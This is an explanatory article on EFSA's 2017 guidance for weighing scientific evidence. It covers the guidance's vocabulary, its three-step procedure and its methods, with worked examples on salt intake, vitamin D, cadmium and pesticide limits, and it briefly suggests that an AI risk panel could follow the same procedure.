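# EFSA's 2017 weight-of-evidence guidance and how an AI risk panel could follow it

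## What the guidance is and the terms it uses

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses food and animal feed risks for the European Union. In August 2017 it published *Guidance on the use of the weight of evidence approach* (Hardy, Benford and colleagues, 2017), which sets out a procedure for drawing a conclusion from evidence of different kinds and uneven quality. The guidance is meant for EFSA's own expert panels, but little in the procedure is specific to food. A panel judging the risks of an AI system also has test scores, trials with people, incident reports and expert opinions that may disagree, and it too has to explain how it reached its conclusion from them.

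The EU founded EFSA in 2002 after several food scares, including mad cow disease and dioxins in animal feed. *Is scientific assessment a scientific discipline?* (Deluyker, 2017) describes EFSA's mission as giving independent scientific advice to Europe's risk managers, the officials who decide what to do about a risk. For EFSA, these are mainly the European Commission and the member states. They send EFSA a question in a document called the Terms of Reference, and they are the first readers of the answer. For example, EFSA might estimate how much of a contaminant a person can eat each week without harm. The Commission and the member states then decide whether to cap the amount in spinach, warn pregnant women or do nothing.

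EFSA was delivering about 500 scientific opinions a year when Deluyker wrote, and it publishes them. Most come from ten panels of outside experts, each with its own field, such as nutrition or genetically modified organisms. EFSA seldom runs its own experiments. Its panels rely on journal articles, reports by other agencies, confidential files, and studies that companies submit to get their products authorised.

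### The problem and the history

Panels that work this way weigh evidence in every opinion, and they did so long before 2017. Their members read the available studies, judged how far to trust the results, and wrote a conclusion. Hardy and colleagues concede that panels mostly did not explain how they got from the studies to the conclusion. For a chemical in food, a panel often rests its assessment on the one study that gives consumers the most protection. This in effect gives that study all the weight and the others none, so it is a form of weighing evidence, though few people would call it that.

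A reader of such an opinion cannot tell whether the panel distrusted a missing study, considered it irrelevant or never found it. The Committee on Toxicity's *Minutes of the meeting held on Tuesday 28th March 2017* (2017) show that a British expert committee had the same problem as EFSA. In late 2014 its members considered their process robust but had not explicitly documented it.

In July 2013, EFSA's Scientific Committee, which harmonises methods across the panels, named three priority topics for new guidance: uncertainty, biological relevance and weight of evidence. It looked for topics that mattered to several panels, that no single panel was already handling, and that were understood well enough to write useful guidance. In November 2016, the committee clarified that the weight-of-evidence document would offer a method for considering different types of evidence together and would not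 list which evidence counts as relevant.

A public consultation on the draft ran from 6 March to 1 May 2017. It drew 154 comments from 20 parties, according to the Food Packaging Forum's *Public consultations on new EFSA guidance*.

When the Committee on Toxicity discussed the draft on 28 March, members found it very long and wanted EFSA to summarise the main points. Since every evaluation involves weighing evidence, they asked the drafters to be more explicit about the type of problem they had in mind. They noted that what EFSA calls "reliability" is called "validity" in other contexts. The draft sorted methods into five classes, which members found so opaque that an assessor would have to force an approach into one of them. They also questioned putting GRADE, a system from clinical medicine for rating the strength of evidence, in the same class as the scheme that the International Agency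 for Research on Cancer uses to classify carcinogens. They disagreed that a quantitative analysis is necessarily more rigorous than other methods, because it can be possible but inappropriate.

On some of these points the published text is close to the British position. Hardy and colleagues now group methods into four classes, with the mere listing of evidence included under professional judgement. They still expect a well-conducted quantitative analysis to be more rigorous in general, but they say it may not suit the evidence and may leave out important considerations. EFSA kept the term "reliability", however, and left GRADE and the cancer agency's scheme in the same class.

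The Scientific Committee adopted the guidance on 12 July 2017 without further changes, and EFSA published it on 3 August. EFSA's *Minutes of the 84th Plenary meeting* (2017) suggest that the panels had mixed reactions. The chair of the nutrition panel expected to apply the guidance without serious problems. The vice-chair of the panel on genetically modified organisms reported that members sometimes had difficulty applying the Committee's general guidance documents, and the chair of the biological hazards panel asked for training specific to each panel.

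### The vocabulary

Most of the terms are ordinary words with a narrower meaning. To see how they fit together, suppose a health ministry asks how much salt the adults of one town eat in a day.

Answering it requires a weight-of-evidence assessment, which Hardy and colleagues define as a process that integrates evidence "to determine the relative support for possible answers to a scientific question". Earlier definitions were narrower. The French food safety agency's, for instance, referred to support for hypotheses. The wider wording matters because EFSA's panels estimate quantities as well as test hypotheses, and the answer to the salt question is a quantity. The procedure does not apply when a single piece of evidence settles a question, because there is nothing to integrate.

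A piece of evidence is any distinct element, such as a study, one of several outcomes of a study, a model, an expert's judgement or a single observation. In the town, one survey of food diaries is a piece of evidence, and so is a local dietitian's estimate. A line of evidence is a set of evidence of similar type. All the diary surveys might form one line, and all the laboratory measurements of salt in residents' urine another. The assessors decide how similar the evidence in a line must be. Some lines can answer the question by themselves (standalone lines), while others can answer it only together with other lines (complementary lines), and this difference affects how assessors combine them.

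Reliability is the extent to which the information in a piece or line of evidence is correct. Bias and random error both reduce it. Food diaries are biased towards low estimates of salt intake because people forget to record crisps and underestimate the salt they add at the table. A urine study of twelve residents may be unbiased but still give an estimate far from the true value because random error is large in such a small sample.

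Relevance is what the evidence would contribute to answering the question if the evidence were fully reliable. To judge it, the assessor assumes that the measurement is perfect and asks how much what was measured still differs from what the ministry wants to know.

The distinction between reliability and relevance matters because evidence can have one without the other. Flawless urine measurements from hospital patients on a low-salt diet are reliable but nearly irrelevant, because they provide almost no information about the town. The food diaries are relevant because they come from the right people in the right place, but they are inaccurate.

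Both faults appear in a worked example that Hardy and colleagues annex to the guidance. The assessors wanted to know whether a compound was mutagenic, meaning it causes changes in DNA. They had no experimental data on it, so they looked up similar compounds and ran nine computer models that predict toxicity from chemical structure. Eight models predicted that the compound was not mutagenic, and the ninth, CAESAR, predicted that it was. CAESAR's prediction was relevant because it concerned the right compound and the right property. But CAESAR scored only 0.719 on an index of how well a model applies to the compound, and the assessors regarded scores above 0.8 as more reliable.

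The other conflicting result came from a similar compound that is mutagenic. The assessors accepted the finding but set it aside as irrelevant, because the likely cause was an epoxide (a small reactive ring containing an oxygen atom), and the compound under assessment has none. They concluded, with a probability of about 90%, that this compound was not mutagenic. One of the eight models that agreed with this conclusion also scored below 0.8, at 0.786, so the assessors marked it down as less reliable too. They were right to do so, because a panel that checks the reliability of only the results it finds inconvenient biases the assessment towards the answer it already favours.

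Consistency is how far the pieces or lines of evidence agree in what they contribute to the answer, after the assessors have allowed for their faults. Suppose the town's diaries give 6 grams of salt a day and the urine measurements give 9 grams. If diarists typically leave out a third of what they eat, the two lines are compatible. If the diaries had given 12 grams, omissions could not explain the gap, and the assessors would have to look for another explanation.

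Relative support is how far the evidence supports one possible answer compared with the others. For salt intake, assessors can express it in words ("probably between 7 and 10 grams") or as probabilities: 10% for less than 7 grams, 75% for 7 to 10, and 15% for more than 10. Hardy and colleagues do not let assessors report only the most likely answer unless they have agreed beforehand with the decision-makers how much support is enough. This is because EFSA's role is to assess the evidence, while the risk manager decides whether a 15% chance of very high salt intake is small enough to ignore.

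### Three steps, and what a panel may choose

The procedure has three steps, which correspond to those that the environmental scientists Suter and Cormier had already distinguished. First, assessors assemble the evidence by searching for it, selecting what to use and grouping it into lines of evidence. Second, they weigh it by evaluating its reliability and relevance in detail. Third, they integrate it by checking its consistency and working out the relative support for each possible answer. In a large assessment, they may go through the steps once for each smaller question that requires combining evidence, and they can return to an earlier step when a later one exposes a weakness.

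EFSA made the guidance unconditional for its own assessments. Whatever the subject, each assessment must clearly document

1. what evidence the assessors considered and how they assembled it into lines of evidence;
2. how they weighed and integrated it, including how they considered reliability, relevance and consistency;
3. what they concluded, as the range of possible answers and the probability of those answers.

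Assessors may express the third item in words or numbers, but they should give numbers if they can when the conclusion directly answers the Terms of Reference.

Hardy and colleagues do not prescribe a method, and they let the assessors decide how far to refine the one they pick. A panel may discuss the evidence or pool the studies statistically in a meta-analysis, but either way it must give a full written account of its reasoning. Even a sophisticated meta-analysis does not comply if the panel fails to say what evidence it considered.

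Tony Hardy, then chair of the Scientific Committee, compared assessment methods to cookery recipes in *Transparency and data quality*, the announcement EFSA published with the guidance. The comparison slightly overstates what the guidance provides, since EFSA requires its panels to document their method but doesn't prescribe one. The drawback is that two panels could take the same studies, choose different methods, reach different conclusions and both comply. Readers could at least find the step where the panels diverged, which they mostly could not do with older opinions.

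The guidance has two companion documents, one for each of the other topics the Committee chose in 2013. *Guidance on the assessment of the biological relevance of data* (Hardy, Benford and colleagues, 2017) helps panels decide whether an observed effect, such as a small change in an animal's liver, is harmful, beneficial or neither. The weight-of-evidence guidance, not this document, covers the reliability of the studies and the integration of the evidence. The uncertainty guidance covers everything that limits confidence in an assessment as a whole, including doubts about how the evidence was weighed. EFSA had tried it out internally and was still revising it in August 2017.

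## Defining the question and assembling the evidence

A panel has to know exactly what it wants to find out before it can collect evidence, but the Terms of Reference often leave this open. In a step EFSA calls problem formulation, the panel interprets the request, decides whether to split it into smaller questions, and identifies which questions require combining evidence.

### A question with one correct answer

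A well-defined question should have only one correct answer, according to Hardy and colleagues. The health ministry's question about how much salt the adults of one town eat in a day has more than one. The average might be 8 grams while the heaviest eaters take 14, so one study could report 8 and another 14, and both would be right. The panel therefore has to specify which figure it wants, such as the average or the 95th percentile (the amount that 95% of adults stay below).

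Signs of a vague question often appear late in an assessment, when the panel has allowed for the faults of every study and the results still disagree. The panel may have missed a fault, or its question may have several correct answers. In the second case, Hardy and colleagues advise making the question more precise or splitting it, and they warn against simply declaring the conflicting studies unreliable or irrelevant.

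One of EFSA's examples is looser than this standard. In 2011 its nutrition panel assessed a company's claim that vitamin D reduces the risk of falling in men and women aged 60 and over. The panel accepted three measures of that risk: the number of falls per person over a period, the total number of falls, and the number of people who fall at least once. Results can differ between these measures. If vitamin D mainly helped people who fall often, it could reduce the total number of falls without changing how many people fall.

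EFSA later gave its panels more help with wording. More, Bampidis and colleagues (2023), in *Guidance on protocol development for EFSA generic scientific assessments*, say that a question should be "operational". This means that assessors can answer it through a scientific assessment and that risk managers understand it in the same way. They recommend a checklist of five elements called APRIO:

- the agent, which is whatever causes the effect;
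- the pathway by which the agent reaches whatever it affects;
- the receptor, which is whoever or whatever experiences the effect;
- the intervention, which is any measure meant to change the exposure or its consequences;
- the output, which is the form the answer will take.

For the salt question, the agent is salt, the pathway is food, the receptor is the town's adults and the output is an average in grams per day. The ministry did not ask about an intervention, such as a limit on salt in bread, so the assessors can leave that element out. Naming the output is especially useful because the panel must then choose between the average and the 95th percentile before it looks at any data.

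EFSA staff who had tried out an earlier draft of this guidance on 21 assessments wanted clearer advice on turning requests into answerable questions. In the 13 complete responses, they gave the draft an average of 2.3 out of 5 for user-friendliness. APRIO partly answers that need, but More and colleagues acknowledge that its advantages still have to be confirmed in real cases.

### Splitting a broad question into a tree

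Most requests are too broad for a panel to answer directly, so it divides them into a tree of smaller questions. For a chemical in food, the tree looks roughly like this:

- Does the chemical in food put people's health at risk?
  - Hazard: what harm can the chemical cause, and at what dose?
    - What harm do studies find in laboratory animals and in people?
    - How does the body absorb, distribute, break down and excrete the chemical?
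    - How does the harm change with the dose?
  - Exposure: how much of the chemical do people take in?
    - How much of it is in each food?
    - How much of each food do people eat?
  - Risk: how does people's exposure compare with the dose that causes harm?

The panel starts with the questions at the bottom of the tree and uses each answer as evidence for the question above. For example, in 2016 EFSA assessed potassium polyaspartate, an additive that stabilises wine. The manufacturer proposed a maximum of 300 milligrams per litre of wine. The panel combined this limit with data on how much wine people drink, and estimated that elderly people with a high intake would consume up to 1.8 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. A person weighing 70 kilograms would reach that amount by drinking about 0.4 litres of wine containing the maximum.

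Rats given the additive for 90 days showed no adverse effects even at the highest dose, 1,000 milligrams per kilogram a day. That dose is about 550 times the highest estimated human intake, and the panel concluded that the proposed use raised no safety concern. It expected the true margin to be larger, because most wines need only 100 to 200 milligrams per litre. A reader who disagrees can change the number that seems wrong and recalculate the margin.

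Some trees are sequences in which one answer can end the assessment. For a health claim such as the one about vitamin D, EFSA's nutrition panel asks whether the company has described the substance well enough, whether the claimed effect is beneficial and measurable in people, and whether consuming the substance causes the effect. If any answer is no, the panel can reject the claim without going further. It asks what dose people need only if all the answers are yes.

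A panel could split questions almost indefinitely. More and colleagues suggest stopping at the level where the assessors need to combine evidence, or where the available data allow them to. A panel may also drop a line of questions, for instance because a route of exposure is highly implausible or the Terms of Reference do not cover it. They add that the reasons for leaving a question out may be more important than the reasons for including one. This makes sense, because readers who can check the answers given may still never notice that a question is missing.

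### Standardised, case-specific and emergency assessments

How much freedom the panel has after this depends on the kind of assessment. Hardy and colleagues distinguish three kinds.

In a standardised assessment, EU legislation or EFSA guidance specifies the questions, the required evidence and the method in advance. Such assessments are common for products that need authorisation, such as pesticides and food additives. Deluyker notes that the company applying for authorisation pays for the required studies.

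In a case-specific assessment, no standard procedure exists, so the assessors decide how to search for evidence, what to select and how to combine it. An AI risk panel would usually be in this position. If a standard procedure covers most of a problem but leaves one part open, the assessors treat only that part as case-specific.

An emergency assessment is one in which the panel has exceptionally little time or few resources. The assessors first check whether they can complete a standard procedure in time. If they can't, they carry out a case-specific assessment with methods quick enough for the deadline. They may report it in less detail than usual.

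Hardy and colleagues illustrate the standardised kind with a pesticide they call Idefix. The assessors want to know what concentration in water is acceptable for fish. The company has submitted a short-term and a long-term test on each of two species, rainbow trout and bluegill sunfish.

| Test | Trout | Bluegill | Value used | Divided by | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acute: concentration that kills half the fish in 5 days | 12 mg/L | 47 mg/L | 12 mg/L | 100 | 0.12 mg/L |
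| Chronic: highest concentration with no observed effect over 35 days | 0.8 mg/L | 0.5 mg/L | 0.5 mg/L | 10 | 0.05 mg/L |

Under the procedure, the assessors take the lowest value in each row and divide it by a fixed safety factor. The lowest value therefore gets all the weight. If the acute result for bluegill had been 470 mg/L instead of 47, the limit would still be 0.12 mg/L. The factors of 100 and 10 are meant to cover uncertainty the tests leave, such as whether other fish are more sensitive than these two. The factors were chosen when the procedure was written, so the assessors don't have to defend them in each case.

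If the lowest value raises concern about the pesticide, however, the assessors may consider an alternative such as the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. For the acute tests this is about 23.7 mg/L, so the limit would rise from 0.12 to about 0.24 mg/L. Because this option applies only after the stricter calculation has raised concern, it can only help the product. The procedure does mention the option in advance, but a reader should still check that the assessors had a scientific reason for using it and did not simply want a higher limit.

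### Identifying and selecting the evidence

Once the question is clear, the panel can start searching for evidence. In a standardised assessment, the company has already done much of this work by submitting a file with the required studies. In a case-specific assessment, the assessors have to decide where to search and what for. At this point they may have seen only titles and keywords, so Hardy and colleagues count anything potentially relevant as evidence. They recommend formal methods such as systematic review, in which assessors search and select by explicit rules, to find more of the evidence and reduce bias in the search. If the search is too narrow, careful weighing later cannot make up for the studies it missed.

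The panel should in principle use all the evidence it has identified, but it may have 2,000 papers and six months, so it screens them and concentrates on the most relevant or most reliable. Hardy and colleagues ask it to keep the rest on file, as a list of references or an archive of documents, and to state in its report what it excluded. When the panel assesses uncertainty, it can then consider how much the exclusions could have affected the answer. If the excluded studies point in the same direction as the included ones, leaving them out probably had little effect. If most of them point the other way, the panel needs to tell readers that its conclusion depends heavily on the selection criteria.

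A panel can also steer an assessment towards a preferred answer most easily when it selects studies, even without meaning to. Suppose it has read 20 studies, of which 12 found harm and 8 did not. It then decides to accept only studies with at least 100 participants, which removes 9 of the 12. A minimum size may look sensible because small studies are less precise, but the panel could have chosen 50 or 200 instead, and it already knew how each choice would affect the result.

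Readers can look for several signs that a panel wrote its criteria after seeing the results:

- the report gives no date for the criteria, or the panel changed them without explaining why;
- a threshold is oddly specific and has no source;
- some of the included studies fail the criterion that the panel used to exclude others;
- most of the excluded studies favour the same answer.

None of these proves bias, but each is a reason to repeat the assessment with different criteria and see whether the conclusion changes.

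EFSA's main safeguard is the protocol, a written plan that the panel completes before it starts the assessment. More and colleagues argue that this makes it harder for assessors to invent a hypothesis to fit the results or to favour evidence that confirms what they expected. EFSA now requires a protocol for all its "generic" assessments, those that are not part of authorising a particular product. The panel can change the plan, but it has to report the change and the reason for it, and ideally should estimate how the change affected the outcome.

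*Persistence of microbiological hazards in food and feed production and processing environments*, an EFSA opinion, followed this approach. The assessors turned the request into answerable questions and sub-questions in advance, described how they were related, and specified the evidence and methods for each. A panel can reuse a standard plan for questions that come up repeatedly. EFSA has published such plans for one field in *Standard protocols for plant health scientific assessments*.

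A protocol gives less protection when it is short or secret. EFSA allows anything from a brief outline to a detailed document with the final search terms and statistical analysis. If the panel knows too little about the available evidence to plan in more detail, it may plan and carry out the data collection first and plan the rest afterwards. This is practical, but the panel then chooses its remaining methods after seeing some of the evidence. EFSA may also keep the protocol internal until it publishes the final assessment, in which case outsiders have to trust EFSA that the plan came first.

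### Grouping the evidence into lines

Panels differ in how finely they divide their evidence. For vitamin D, the nutrition panel put six randomised trials into a single line of evidence. For food additives, Hardy and colleagues treat each type of study in each species as a separate line, so a 90-day study in rats and a 90-day study in dogs count as two. Either approach can work if the assessors explain why they grouped the evidence that way. They should also number the lines, say which are standalone and which are complementary, and identify any that are conclusions from questions lower in the tree.

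The fish example contains both types of evidence. The acute tests on trout and bluegill are standalone, because the assessors could calculate a limit from either test alone. A toxicity value and its safety factor are complementary, because the assessors need both to calculate a limit. Similarly, to judge whether a chemical endangers consumers, the panel needs data on both how toxic it is and how much of it consumers eat.

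This difference limits the methods that a panel can use later. It can compare standalone lines, choose between them or pool them in a meta-analysis, because they answer the same question. It can't average complementary lines, such as a toxic dose and a daily intake. Instead, it needs a model of how they fit together, which here could mean dividing the dose by the intake to get a margin of safety. If one of two standalone lines turns out to be worthless, the panel still has an answer, though a weaker one, whereas losing a complementary line leaves it without an answer until it finds a substitute.

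Grouping can also make evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose a laboratory tests one group of volunteers and reports five outcomes. If the panel treats each outcome as a separate line of evidence, a reader sees five lines in agreement, but a single mistake in recruiting the volunteers could have distorted all five. The panel can easily check for this problem by looking for the same study, dataset or group of people in more than one line.

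EFSA's pesticides panel came close to this problem when it assessed which pesticides affect the nervous system in a similar way, so that their effects might add up. The assessors rated each pesticide on four lines of evidence, including whether the effect depended on the dose and whether it was visible as a clinical sign. They gave the fungicide tebuconazole one plus sign on each of these two lines, both based on the same study, in which rats salivated at the highest dose. A reader who added up the plus signs would therefore count the same rats twice. The experts did not simply add them up to reach their conclusion, so they could allow for the overlap.

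### Data gaps and earlier reviews

A data gap is easiest to see in a standardised assessment, because assessors can compare the company's file with the list of studies required by legislation or guidance. Hardy and colleagues ask them to record any missing line of evidence alongside the lines they have. How much the gap matters depends on whether the other evidence can answer the question or substitute for what is missing. For example, assessors may be able to use results for a chemically similar substance if the rules allow it.

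Assessors can also make the limit stricter. To set an acceptable daily intake, EFSA usually takes a dose that caused no harm in animals and divides it by 100, allowing a factor of 10 for differences between animals and humans and another factor of 10 for differences among people. If the data are deficient, the assessors may add a further factor. A factor of 2, for example, would halve the acceptable intake. If required studies are missing, they may refuse to set an intake and ask for more tests.

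A gap in the evidence can remain even when all the required studies have been submitted. EFSA's animal feed panel assessed maduramicin, a drug that farmers add to chicken feed to control a parasite. The company supplied two studies of how well chickens tolerated it. In one, the feed did not contain the intended amount of the drug. The other tested too few birds for some of its measurements to be of much use. The panel could not work out a margin of safety, and it reported this instead of treating the highest proposed dose as safe.

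A case-specific assessment may have no list of required studies, so a panel can overlook a gap because nobody expected any evidence there. The best remedy is to write such a list before searching. More and colleagues make this part of the protocol, in which the panel specifies what evidence it needs, even though the best possible data may not exist. The panel may also have nobody it can ask for more tests. Deluyker explains that public institutions pay for research on contaminants. EFSA has no budget to fill the gaps itself, so it points them out to the organisations that fund research.

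Panels often find that somebody has already reviewed the same subject. Ideally, they should still obtain and evaluate the original studies, but EFSA's guidance allows a panel to rely on the earlier review if it lacks the time or money to get them all. The panel must then take into account and document any differences between the old question and the new one, and any weaknesses in how the reviewers selected and assessed the evidence.

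The vitamin D assessment shows why the original studies matter. The company submitted a meta-analysis of eight trials. The nutrition panel examined the trials and found that two were not relevant to the claim, so the dose analysis had to be repeated with the remaining six. If the panel had accepted the company's pooled result, those two trials would have influenced its advice on dose without anyone noticing.

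Reviews can also cause double counting. If a panel lists a review and the studies in it as separate pieces of evidence, those studies count twice. The same happens when it lists two reviews that cover mostly the same studies.

### Cadmium: nine lines and one choice

EFSA's 2009 assessment of cadmium shows how much can depend on the choice between lines of evidence. Cadmium is a toxic metal that most non-smokers get mainly from food. The body absorbs only 3–5% of dietary cadmium but keeps what it absorbs in the kidneys and liver, with a half-life of 10 to 30 years. EFSA's contaminants panel wanted a reference point, a level of cadmium in the body from which it could work out a safe intake. Finding that level belongs to the hazard branch of the tree.

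The panel reviewed studies that compared cadmium in people's urine with signs of damage to the kidneys or bones. Hardy and colleagues summarise the evidence as nine lines, one for each biomarker (a measurable sign of an effect in the body). Five concerned the kidneys:

1. N-acetyl-glucosaminidase, an enzyme;
2. beta-2-microglobulin, a small protein;
3. alpha-1-microglobulin, another small protein;
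4. retinol-binding protein;
5. protein in the urine overall.

The other four concerned bone: its mineral density, the activity of the enzyme alkaline phosphatase, calcium in the blood, and parathyroid hormone.

The panel chose beta-2-microglobulin, a protein that healthy kidneys largely keep out of the urine. It pooled 35 studies in a meta-analysis to estimate how the protein rises with cadmium. The studies suited this analysis because they reported the marker as a continuous measurement. The panel chose 300 micrograms per gram of creatinine as the level that would count as a sign of damage. Creatinine is a waste product that people excrete fairly steadily, so dividing by it corrects for how diluted the urine is. People above that level tend to lose kidney function faster as they age and have higher mortality.

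Finally, the panel estimated how much cadmium would raise the share of people above the cut-off by 5%. To be cautious, it used the lower confidence limit of this estimate, 4 micrograms of cadmium per gram of creatinine, as the reference point. Hardy and colleagues note that the cut-off may overestimate the risk but protects the most sensitive groups.

The summary table in the guidance names the eight lines of evidence that the panel did not choose and records that the panel compared reliability, relevance and consistency by expert judgement. It gives no study count, rating or reason for rejection for any of the eight. The numbering is also inconsistent. Beta-2-microglobulin is line 2 in the list but "LOE 1" (line of evidence 1) in the results, and the numbering restarts at 1 for the bone markers. A reader looking for line 1 could therefore find the enzyme or bone density.

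The missing reasons matter because the rejected lines of evidence could have led to a different reference point. If, for example, the bone studies showed damage at 2 micrograms of cadmium per gram of creatinine, a limit based on 4 would protect people's kidneys but not their bones, however cautious the kidney cut-off was. The 35 studies do not settle this, because the most studied marker may not be the one that responds at the lowest dose.

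The panel may well have had good reasons. It consulted earlier assessments by American and international bodies, and the table only summarises its 139-page opinion. It did this work eight years before the guidance existed. But Hardy and colleagues present the table as an illustration of how to summarise such an assessment, and a panel that copied it would leave out the details of rejected markers, which a sceptical reader most needs. One row for each rejected marker would be enough, with the number of studies, the main reason for rejecting it and, where the data allow, the reference point it would have given.

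## Weighing the evidence for reliability and relevance

The cadmium table gives no ratings for the eight markers the panel rejected. A panel produces such ratings when it weighs the evidence, the second step of the procedure. Hardy and colleagues divide this step into three substeps:

1. decide which considerations matter;
2. choose the methods for weighing and integrating the evidence;
3. apply the methods and summarise the results.

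### Deciding which considerations matter

A panel can weigh its evidence by reliability and relevance, and consider consistency later, when it integrates the evidence. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) bases its assessments on EFSA's guidance, and BfR's *Weight of Evidence* lists all three considerations.

To judge reliability, EFSA asks how different the evidence might be if the information in it were correct. To judge relevance, assessors also consider how uncertain it is to extrapolate from what a study measured to what they want to know. For example, the reliability of the rat study of potassium polyaspartate, a wine additive, depends on whether the rats received the intended dose and whether the laboratory examined enough of them to notice harm. Its relevance depends on how well results from rats dosed for 90 days apply to people who drink wine for decades, which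 would be uncertain even if the study were perfect.

Assessors judge the relevance of a complementary line of evidence by what it is supposed to contribute. Data on wine consumption supply the intake, so assessors should ask whether the survey describes the elderly people who drink most. They should not mark the data down for lacking information on toxicity.

Many fields already have their own lists of criteria. A panel may use one if it checks that the list covers every relevant aspect of reliability, relevance and consistency. To help with this, Hardy and colleagues sort the criteria from 14 publications under their own three considerations. The main results are:

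| Familiar criterion | EFSA's consideration | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk of bias, imprecision | Reliability | They affect whether the study correctly represents what happened in it |
| Confounding | Relevance | Something other than the agent in question may have caused the effect |
| Indirectness | Relevance | The study's subjects or conditions differ from those in the question |
| Peer review, standard methods, full reporting | Reliability and relevance | They influence judgements about both |
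| Size of effect, response to dose | Reliability and relevance | They make an effect more likely to be real and to have the suspected cause |
| Reproducibility, biological plausibility | Consistency | They concern agreement with other evidence or with established theory |

The table lists confounding under relevance, although epidemiologists usually call it a bias. Suppose a survey finds that people who take vitamin D fall less often, but these people also exercise more. The survey may have recorded every tablet and every fall correctly, but the difference in falls may be due to exercise, while the question was about vitamin D. A panel could reasonably count this as poor reliability instead, as long as it marks the study down only once. Many risk-of-bias checklists include confounding, so a panel that uses one to assess reliability would penalise the same fault twice if it also lowered the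 study's relevance.

Sorting the criteria also exposes gaps. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill published the best-known list in 1965, for judging whether an association is causal. None of his criteria falls under reliability alone. A panel that used only his list could therefore accept badly measured data because the pattern in them looked causal.

Some authors treat the "strength" of evidence as a separate consideration. Suter and Cormier use the word for a large effect or a clear trend. Hardy and colleagues don't make it a fourth consideration because they think it already contributes to reliability and relevance. A large effect is less likely to be a chance result, which makes the evidence more reliable. It is also more likely to come from the suspected cause and to be big enough to matter, which makes the evidence more relevant. A separate score for strength would count these advantages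 twice. A large bias can also produce a large effect. For example, if the staff who record falls know who took vitamin D, they may report a big reduction for that reason alone.

### Four families of method

The panel chooses its weighing and integration methods together because one choice restricts the other. Some methods do both jobs at once. Others produce results the panel can't use later. For example, if the panel has described six trials only in words, it has no numbers to average. To divide a toxic dose by an intake, it needs the intake in milligrams, not a rating of "moderate".

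Hardy and colleagues sort the available methods into four families. The vitamin D assessment contains examples of two, and its evidence can illustrate the other two.

In **best professional judgement**, experts list the evidence, discuss it and write a conclusion. EFSA's nutrition panel used this method to decide whether vitamin D reduces falls. The panel first checks whether trials are relevant to a claim, and then examines their reliability, including randomisation, placebos and whether the participants knew which treatment they received. It does not score the trials. Five of the six vitamin D trials found fewer falls at daily doses of 800 to 1,000 international units (20 to 25 micrograms). The sixth tested doses from 200 to 800 units and found no effect, but the panel thought the trial might have been too small to detect one. The panel concluded that vitamin D reduces the risk of falling.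 This method can use almost any kind of evidence, but it has no rule that links the evidence to the conclusion. A reader can't tell how much weight the panel gave the sixth trial, or whether other experts would have given it the same weight.

**Causal criteria.** Experts work through an explicit list, such as Bradford Hill's, to decide whether one thing causes another. The Federal Register (1998), the US government's official journal, printed a similar list for ecological risks. A consistent association and a response that changes with the dose support a causal link, while an effect that appears before its supposed cause counts against one. The evidence on vitamin D and falls meets some of these criteria. In the trials, people took the supplements before the researchers counted their falls, and an effect is plausible because vitamin D is important for muscle function. But the pooled data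 showed no clear relationship between dose and effect. The criteria alone don't determine how much this should count against the criteria that were met. They also can't be used to estimate a quantity, such as how much salt a town eats.

In a rating scheme, assessors grade the evidence by set rules. In GRADE, the system from clinical medicine, a body of evidence can have high, moderate, low or very low certainty. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. Assessors lower the rating for faults such as risk of bias, imprecision or indirectness, and can raise it for a large effect or a response to dose. The nutrition panel also had five observational studies of vitamin D. Under GRADE these would start at low, and their inconsistent results could take them down to very low. The panel didn't use GRADE but treated the studies similarly, dismissing them because they were inconsistent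 and it couldn't rule out confounding. The reasons for a grade are easier to follow in a rating scheme than in a discussion. However, none of the schemes Hardy and colleagues list uses formal probability, so a risk manager can't tell from a grade of "moderate" how likely the conclusion is to be true.

**Quantification** methods include statistical models, computer models that predict toxicity, and formal decision analysis. The standard example is meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies into one estimate. The simplest version weights each study by 1 divided by the square of its standard error, a measure of random error. Suppose two studies measure salt in urine to estimate how much salt a town's adults eat. One gives 9 grams a day with a standard error of 0.5, so its weight is 4. The other gives 8 grams with a standard error of 1, so its weight is 1. The pooled estimate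 is (4 × 9 + 1 × 8) ÷ 5 = 8.8 grams a day.

Adding a large survey of food diaries that gives 6 grams with a standard error of 0.2, and so has a weight of 25, lowers the pooled estimate to about 6.5 grams. The survey dominates because it is precise, even though people forget to write down some of what they eat. A random-effects model, which allows for real differences between studies, gives about 7.6 grams with a much wider margin of error. That margin reflects the disagreement between the studies but doesn't show which one is biased. Hardy and colleagues point out that common forms of meta-analysis capture only the aspects of reliability and consistency that show up in the variability of the data.

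Experts can correct for such faults before pooling, using methods such as one by Turner and colleagues that Hardy and colleagues cite. If the panel judges that diaries miss a third of the salt, it can raise the survey's estimate from 6 to 9 grams. Because it isn't sure of the correction, it might also increase the standard error to 1. The pooled estimate then returns to about 8.8 grams. The correction is an expert judgement, but readers can see it and try a different one.

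The nutrition panel used meta-analysis to choose the dose of vitamin D. In the pooled trials, the risk of falling was 17% lower at 800 to 1,000 units a day (risk ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.92). The panel found no significant sign of publication bias, the tendency for disappointing results to remain unpublished, and adjusting for it changed the ratio only to 0.85 (0.75 to 0.96). The panel could draw no conclusion from the trials about doses of 200 to 600 units, so it recommended 800.

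The nutrition panel did not use the pooled result to decide whether vitamin D works at all. When Hardy and colleagues wrote, the panel had never relied on a meta-analysis to judge cause and effect. It had the same six trials for both questions, so a reader might fairly ask why the pooled result was good enough for one and not the other.

### Choosing among the methods

Hardy and colleagues offer seven criteria for comparing methods:

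- **Time needed.** An urgent assessment may require a quick method, at some cost in rigour.
- **Amount and nature of the evidence.** Meta-analysis, for instance, needs studies that are similar enough to combine.
- **Availability of guidance.** Instructions should be public and, ideally, peer-reviewed or widely accepted.
- **Expertise needed.** Some methods require statisticians or programmers, and so does checking the results.
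- **Transparency and reproducibility.** A reader should be able to follow the route from the data to the conclusion, and a repeat with the same data should give a consistent result.
- **Variability and uncertainty.** The method should report both at every step, preferably in numbers, and carry them through to the conclusion.
- **Ease of understanding.** Assessors and risk managers should be able to grasp the principles.

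Nobody had formally tested these criteria when EFSA published them, and panels don't have to use them. The criteria can also conflict. For example, a complex statistical model may handle uncertainty best but be the hardest for a risk manager to understand. Hardy and colleagues let the panel decide which criteria matter most in each case. This is sensible, but a panel could use that freedom to justify a method it had already chosen, so it should record the criteria that counted against its choice as well as those in favour.

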